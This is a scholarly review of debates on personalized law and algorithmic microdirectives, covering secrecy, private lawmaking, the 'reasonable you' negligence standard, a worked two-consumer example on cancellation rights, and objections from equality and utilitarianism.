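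Openness is harder to reconcile with delayed revelation. Barry and colleagues argue that the more regulators disclose about an algorithm, the easier it becomes to manipulate. A taxpayer who knew the objective, design and data behind a secret formula would know much of the formula itself. Casey and Niblett recommend disclosing these things and also see a use for secrecy, but they don't say how to combine the two. The government could publish the details after the tax year ended and use a new formula for the next one. Verstein suggests letting elected representatives inspect and reform the code while the public sees only the general law. Voters would then have to trust their representatives to understand the code.

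### Who should supply the algorithm?

Casey and Niblett worry that a private supplier of the software could exploit its early knowledge of the code or data, or favor the parties it deals with most often. It might also pursue only part of the law's objective. A private enforcer of copyright, for example, may focus on reducing infringement and care less about protecting lawful uses. They want the state to supply or regulate the software early, because they expect private systems to spread long before legislatures respond.

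Verstein argues that private bodies will often be the best makers of personalized law. He uses "lawmaker" broadly, to include the drafter of a contract and a boss who gives orders. One reason is access to data. To set a personal speed limit, Google would have to track the driver's location and driving history, and it could deliver the limit over the same connection. Sending everything through the Department of Transportation would only add a step. He also thinks that secrecy can encourage good work. A company that writes an excellent public rule can't stop its rivals from copying it, but it can profit from an algorithm they can't reproduce. So he sees a benefit in the same opacity that makes Casey and Niblett want regulation. But he also assumes that people could audit the speed-limit software if necessary, which narrows the disagreement.

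Verstein also shows that commodity exchanges were already using person-specific commands in 2019. These exchanges limit the size of each trader's position so that nobody gains too much power over a market. On the Chicago Board of Trade, a trader whose position in treasury bond futures reached $1 billion had to stop buying until the exchange told her whether she could continue. The exchange based its decision on facts such as her trading strategy and whether she was hedging against a business risk. A limit that applied to everybody took effect only at $3 billion. Exchange officials, not an algorithm, issued these commands, and some traders resented them. One who had ignored a reduced limit complained that nobody had told him to get out while he was losing half a million dollars. Verstein suggests that limits driven by data might seem more legitimate, and Casey and Niblett hope for much the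 same from precommitment.

The example supports private lawmaking for exchanges better than it does for roads. Traders agree to an exchange's rules and can, to some degree, take their business elsewhere, but a driver with only one road to her house has no such choice, as Verstein himself says. A company might still run a system of personal speed limits, but its customers' consent would not give it the authority to weigh their time against other people's safety.

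### Is perfect compliance a good aim?

Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, doubts that law should aspire to this kind of precision. He sees the microdirective as part of an old ambition to make legal norms settle every case and to make people always obey them. He considers perfect norms and perfect compliance false ideals. He argues that if each citizen receives commands that apply only to her, and only the state knows what everyone else has received, citizens can no longer put themselves in one another's place. He expects solidarity to break down as a result. He also fears that people who never have to work out what a norm requires will lose the ability to do so, and with it the ability to criticize the law.

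Günther's worry about solidarity seems too strong as a general claim. People rarely know their neighbors' tax bills, but they can argue about tax rates because the rates are public. They could argue about a personalized speed limit in the same way if they knew how much weight it gave to safety and to travel time. Delayed revelation would take away some of that knowledge, so the objection is strongest against laws whose content is hidden.

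Günther's worry about moral judgment applies more directly to a car that slows itself down than to a dashboard that displays 51.2, since the driver can still ignore the dashboard. But even with the dashboard, she no longer has to ask what speed would be reasonable. Whether people's judgment would decay is an empirical question, and Günther offers arguments rather than measurements. He accepts that the use of such technology is a matter of degree, and says it would be hard to object publicly to preventing harm from speeding or drunk driving, even with a chip in the car. He worries that such controls could spread so far that nobody has to take responsibility for obeying the law. People who can't break an unjust law also lose one way of building pressure to change it. Strict precommitment would remove another, because no judge could decline to apply the law where it plainly did harm.

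## How does the framework compare with Ben-Shahar and Porat's personalized law?

Casey and Niblett set out what lawmakers must decide before personalizing a law. Omri Ben-Shahar of the University of Chicago and Ariel Porat of Tel Aviv University argue that lawmakers should personalize many laws, and work through the details one area of law at a time. They wrote about accidents in 2016 and about consumer contracts for the 2019 symposium. Their 2021 book adds criminal law, disclosure, compensation and legal age limits.

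### The "reasonable you" standard

Courts normally judge a defendant's care against that of an ordinary, prudent person. In an 1837 English case, a man who had caused a fire asked the court to allow for his limited intelligence. The court refused, because liability would then be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". Courts have since adjusted the standard for some groups. They may expect less of a child and they expect more of a doctor, but they still compare the doctor with the average doctor in her field. In *Personalizing Negligence Law* (2016), Ben-Shahar and Porat want courts to ask what care was reasonable for the particular defendant.

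They imagine a 65-year-old driving at 35 miles per hour who hits a child chasing a ball. A court today would ask whether 35 was a safe speed for a driver with average reactions. Under the "reasonable you" standard, it would ask whether 35 was safe for him. The court could start with his age, which is a crude measure, and also look at his driving record and perhaps at data on how careful he is in the rest of his life, much as insurers do when pricing a policy.

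Ben-Shahar and Porat distinguish between a person's riskiness and her skill. Risk-based personalization responds to how much danger she creates at a given level of care. A driver with poor eyesight is more dangerous than others at any speed, so she should drive more slowly. Skill-based personalization responds to how well she can use a precaution. If an expensive safety device works only for someone with technical skill, it may make sense to require it only of drivers who have that skill. One approach can demand more of a person while the other demands less, so a sharp-eyed engineer might have to buy the device but be allowed to drive faster than her neighbors. Ben-Shahar and Porat find risk-based personalization easier to defend in many cases, on grounds of both efficiency and justice.

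Existing law may already do some of this. Steel, in *Reasonable You*, points out that a clumsy person has to take more precautions than other people to be equally safe. So if a court today thinks the standard sets a speed, the 65-year-old can drive at 35 like everyone else without being liable, but if it thinks the standard sets a level of risk, he has to slow down.

### Two consumers and the right to cancel

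Ben-Shahar and Porat's symposium essay, *Personalizing Mandatory Rules in Contract Law*, is about protections that consumers cannot sign away, such as the right to cancel a purchase within a few days. Ben-Shahar and Porat argue that 72 hours may be too short for a confused borrower, while two weeks may be more than an experienced online shopper needs. They illustrate the gains from personalization with two types of consumer, in equal numbers. The figures are in dollars, and each net figure is the protection's value to the consumer minus its cost to the seller.

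| Level of protection | Type A | Type B | Net for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Low | 8 − 10 = −2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 2 |
| High | 12 − 20 = −8 | 10 − 4 = 6 | −2 |

Type A values protection more than type B does, but protecting her costs the seller much more, perhaps because she cancels often or returns goods in worse condition. If everyone must have the same level of protection, a low level is best and yields $2. If the level can vary, the law should give A no protection and B high protection, which yields $6.

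What each consumer ends up with also depends on whether the seller may charge them different prices. Ben-Shahar and Porat assume that competition keeps the price of protection equal to its cost, and that each consumer gets another $1 of benefit from the product. Their figures then give these results:

| Protection | Price | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (low) | Uniform | 3 | 1 | 4 |
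| Uniform (low) | Personalized | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Personalized | Uniform | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Personalized | Personalized | 1 | 7 | 8 |

When protection and price are both uniform, each consumer pays $6, the average of $10 and $2, so B subsidizes A. If protection stays uniform but the seller can charge each consumer the true cost, A leaves the market because she would have to pay $10 for benefits worth $9. She also leaves if protection is personalized but the price is uniform. The seller would charge each consumer $2, but A would get no protection, and the product alone benefits her by only $1. When both are personalized, A pays nothing for protection, B pays $4, and both stay.

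Full personalization produces the largest total, but A's gain falls from $3 to $1. She values the protection more than B does, but she loses it because the objective is to maximize the total and she is expensive to protect. B gains $6 and could compensate her, but the scheme doesn't require him to. If lawmakers thought a dollar for A mattered more than three times as much as a dollar for B, they would do better to keep the uniform law. The data about the two consumers would be the same however lawmakers weighted their dollars, so choosing between the laws requires an answer to Casey and Niblett's first question.

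Ben-Shahar and Porat acknowledge that if the type A consumers are poorer or less educated, personalization can defeat the purpose of protecting them. But they point out that these consumers often subsidize the others instead, because sophisticated consumers may make more use of their rights. Mandatory compensation for injuries, for instance, is worth more to people with high incomes, who have more earnings to lose. If everyone pays the same price for the product, poorer customers help pay for richer customers' coverage.

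Casey and Niblett have a different worry, that this proposal may destroy the data it depends on. Full personalization is meant to give people what they would have chosen in a well-functioning market. Once a mandatory rule covers all type A consumers, lawmakers may no longer learn how their preferences are changing or what they would do without the rule. The loss of information would probably be worse for type B consumers. Ben-Shahar and Porat let sellers offer more protection than the law requires, so type A consumers could show that they wanted more by buying it, but type B consumers could not show that they now wanted less.

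Older data would not fill the gap very well. Ben-Shahar and Porat warn against setting personalized levels mainly from past behavior, because they expect people to overuse a protection when everybody pays the same price for it. Some random variation would help, as Casey and Niblett suggest for algorithms that learn from bail decisions. It would also be easier to accept here, since a shorter cancellation period for a few shoppers is much milder than releasing defendants at random.

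### Facts about the person and facts about the situation

In *Personalized Law* (2021), Ben-Shahar and Porat call contextualization "the old precision law" and personalization the new one. Ben-Shahar explains in *What Is Personalized Law?* that the law already requires more care on a dark, rainy night but rarely adjusts for who is driving. Casey and Niblett treat both the rain and the driver's experience as context.

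Ben-Shahar and Porat's distinction is useful because it shows where the argument about equality starts. Drivers have no grievance against each other when rain lowers everyone's speed limit, but a driver whose limit is lower than her neighbor's in the same weather will want a reason for the difference.

Timothy Endicott, who wrote *The Death of Law* with Karen Yeung, thinks much of what Ben-Shahar and Porat call personalized law is just better general law. In *Law is Impersonal*, he discusses an example from their book in which a man gets a $97 parking fine and a friend with a lower income gets a $39 one. Endicott is happy with this if the authorities can administer it well, but he says a general rule with a multiplier for high earners would produce both fines. Finland already links some fines to income. Endicott objects to something more radical, such as a tax bill that a machine calculates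 from all the data it has on a person's spending, with no rule she could check it against.

Mayson's *But What Is Personalized Law?* (2022) helps connect the two projects by identifying two shifts in personalized law. Lawmakers move from prescribing conduct, such as driving no faster than 55 mph, toward prescribing an outcome, such as an acceptable level of risk. They also specify more fully in advance what each person must do. These shifts correspond fairly closely to Casey and Niblett's two questions, since lawmakers who prescribe an outcome have to choose one, and lawmakers who specify more in advance have to communicate the result to the people concerned.

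A law can make either shift without the other. A court applying the "reasonable you" standard after an accident judges the driver by the risk he created, but he could not have known beforehand exactly what speed the court would accept. If a statute set a limit of 50 for new drivers and 60 for everyone else, drivers would know exactly what to do, but the statute would not state any outcome. Microdirectives and the personal speed limits in Ben-Shahar and Porat's book make both shifts. The 2016 article mostly concerns what the standard should be, so Casey and Niblett's question about timing is a useful addition.

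### Is it equal treatment?

Ben-Shahar responds to the objection that personalized law violates equality by arguing that uniform treatment is unjust when people differ in relevant ways. He gives the example of longer cancellation rights for people who are poorer, less educated or prone to mistakes. He also thinks personalization can reduce the law's reliance on race, sex and age, because an algorithm would consider many facts about a person and give each one only a little weight, so that each person is eventually "a pool of one".

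That phrase is misleading. An algorithm can use a driver's record to predict her future only by comparing her with other drivers who had similar records. Mayson, drawing on the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, argues that all rules have to generalize in some way. Using more facts makes the comparison closer, and often fairer, but a careful driver whose risk the algorithm overestimates could still complain that she is treated worse because of accidents caused by people who resemble her.

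Steel suggests a better argument from equality. Suppose each of us is morally required to bear a certain burden to avoid harming others. Under a standard based on the ordinary person's burden, people who find it unusually hard to take care have to bear too much. Personalized standards could equalize the burden. This is a good argument for taking account of skill, but it doesn't obviously support risk-based personalization, which places a heavier burden on the driver with poor eyesight than on her neighbor. Ben-Shahar and Porat say that people who create more risk are more to blame and owe more care, but the driver isn't to blame for her poor eyesight, though she may be to blame for driving fast with it.

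Race is a harder problem. Mayson thinks that rules aimed at social outcomes and driven by big data are likely to affect racial groups differently. Ben-Shahar agrees that a personalized law must not classify people as more dangerous merely because of discriminatory policies toward them, and suggests that it could treat people who have faced greater hardship more favorably. But someone would have to work out how much of a person's predicted risk comes from past discrimination, and records do not contain that information.

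*The Political Economy of Personalized Law* (2024) argues that uniform rules can also protect minorities and make injustice easier to detect, and that personalization undercuts legal activism. If everybody has the same right to cancel a contract, a legislature can't weaken it for a minority without weakening it for the majority too. If each consumer has her own cancellation period, the legislature could shorten it for some people without most voters noticing.

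*Ethical Perspectives on Personalized Law* (Hellgardt, 2026) makes one of the fullest recent cases against Ben-Shahar and Porat's approach. Much of private law balances one person's interests against another's. Hellgardt thinks personalization therefore has to be reciprocal, because a law tailored to one side's needs ignores the individuality of the other. He also expects personalization to hurt vulnerable consumers. When sophisticated buyers have to accept protections they don't need, they add to the group's bargaining power and help keep prices average. If the law exempts them, the remaining buyers face higher prices or weaker rights.

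The charge of one-sidedness does not fit the two-consumer example, where the seller's costs help determine the level of protection. But the example supports Hellgardt's fear about redistribution if the type A consumers are the vulnerable ones. Since Ben-Shahar and Porat can point to cases where the uniform rule favors the rich, lawmakers would have to check who subsidizes whom for each protection before they personalized it.

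Hellgardt also argues that personal speed limits would make highways more dangerous, because nobody could tell who was breaking the law. Ben-Shahar and Porat argued in 2016 that personalized standards could make the risks to potential victims steadier, even though drivers' speeds would vary more, because the more dangerous drivers would drive more slowly. That is plausible for a pedestrian crossing a road, but less so for drivers on a highway, where differences in speed endanger the cars around them.

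### Can personalization serve any goal of any law?

Ben-Shahar writes that personalized law "could advance any goal of any law", while Casey and Niblett expect disagreement over goals to be the biggest obstacle to it. Both could be right, since personalized law may be able to serve any goal and still be useless to people who cannot agree on one. Toivonen, Ketola and Haapio (2025), in *Transforming Norms*, note that scholars of personalized law see the need for explicit goals as a strength, because lawmakers could then measure whether their rules worked. This depends on lawmakers being able to state their goals in advance, but Klass doubts that they can.

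The claim about "any goal" is too broad in any case. Ben-Shahar and Porat support it by comparing law with medicine, which often works better when doctors tailor it to the patient. Porat suggested in UChicago News' *Could personalized laws help create a more equal society?* that nobody had seriously considered doing the same for law because it had mostly not been feasible. Endicott answers that medicine exists to treat the patient, so uniform treatment has no value beyond saving money. Law often needs uniformity to achieve its purpose, as with the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Ben-Shahar and Porat use that example too and agree that personalizing the rule would be a disaster.

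Ben-Shahar accepts other limits too. He thinks personalization is poorly suited to public and constitutional law, where a person's right may be worth much more to society than to her. Someone who never votes may not value the right, but a democracy has reasons to keep voting rights equal. He also thinks laws that protect reputation, family life, privacy or mental health are hard to personalize, because the necessary information is sensitive and difficult to verify.

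One case in the symposium essay is harder to classify. Landlords have to keep homes fit to live in, and tenants can't waive this protection. Ben-Shahar and Porat suggest giving some tenants more than the minimum. They would also consider giving less to a healthy law student who would rather rent a poor apartment and spend the savings on a trip to Europe, especially if she could leave at any time without a penalty. This makes sense if the rule exists to make tenants better off by their own standards, but it defeats the rule's purpose if the rule exists because nobody should have to live in such conditions. Lawmakers could not work out which purpose to adopt by collecting more data about the student.

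Eidenmueller thinks Ben-Shahar and Porat avoid this sort of question by emphasizing precision. In his view, the best justification for personalized law is utilitarian. Utilitarianism and personalized law both start from the individual, and an algorithm could maximize welfare with far more information than lawmakers have ever had. He finds utilitarianism highly problematic and warns that pursuing it without compromise would turn a state into "a totalitarian dystopia". He would give personalized law a limited role and have states focus on controlling personalization by powerful companies.

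The two-consumer example supports his diagnosis, since its benchmark is the sum of everyone's gains. But people who reject utilitarianism can also use personal facts. Retributive sentencing depends on them, and a fine linked to income can aim at equal hardship. Eidenmueller's warning about dystopia applies most strongly to a state that personalizes everything to increase total welfare, and Ben-Shahar's limits would rule out much of that.

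Coglianese (2022), in *Moving Toward Personalized Law*, is more hopeful. He identifies three challenges, completeness, consensus and currency, but argues that custom and competence could still lead the public to accept personalized law, roughly because people might get used to it and see that it worked. Like Casey and Niblett, he says it only has to be better than the law we have. Acceptance is also easier to get than agreement. Many drivers put up with a speed limit without knowing its purpose or endorsing it, though they might be less willing to put up with a limit that applied only to them.

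Toivonen and colleagues would avoid much of the difficulty by personalizing how the state communicates the law and leaving most rules as they are. They cite an international survey in which nearly 20 percent of adults were at the second-lowest level for reading, numeracy and problem-solving, able to follow short texts but not typical legal documents. An AI assistant could explain a credit agreement to such a person in plain language and in light of her finances, though they acknowledge that it might explain the agreement wrongly. In Casey and Niblett's terms, this proposal addresses communication and mostly leaves the objective alone. It would help a borrower who doesn't understand her right to cancel, but it wouldn't give her more time to use that right if she needed it.

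In *The Plausibility of Algorithmic Legal Commands* (2026), Ben-Shahar starts from the same premise as Casey and Niblett and directly examines whether quantifying a rule's objectives in advance is possible, or even desirable. Niblett published a short piece under the same title in the same journal that year.
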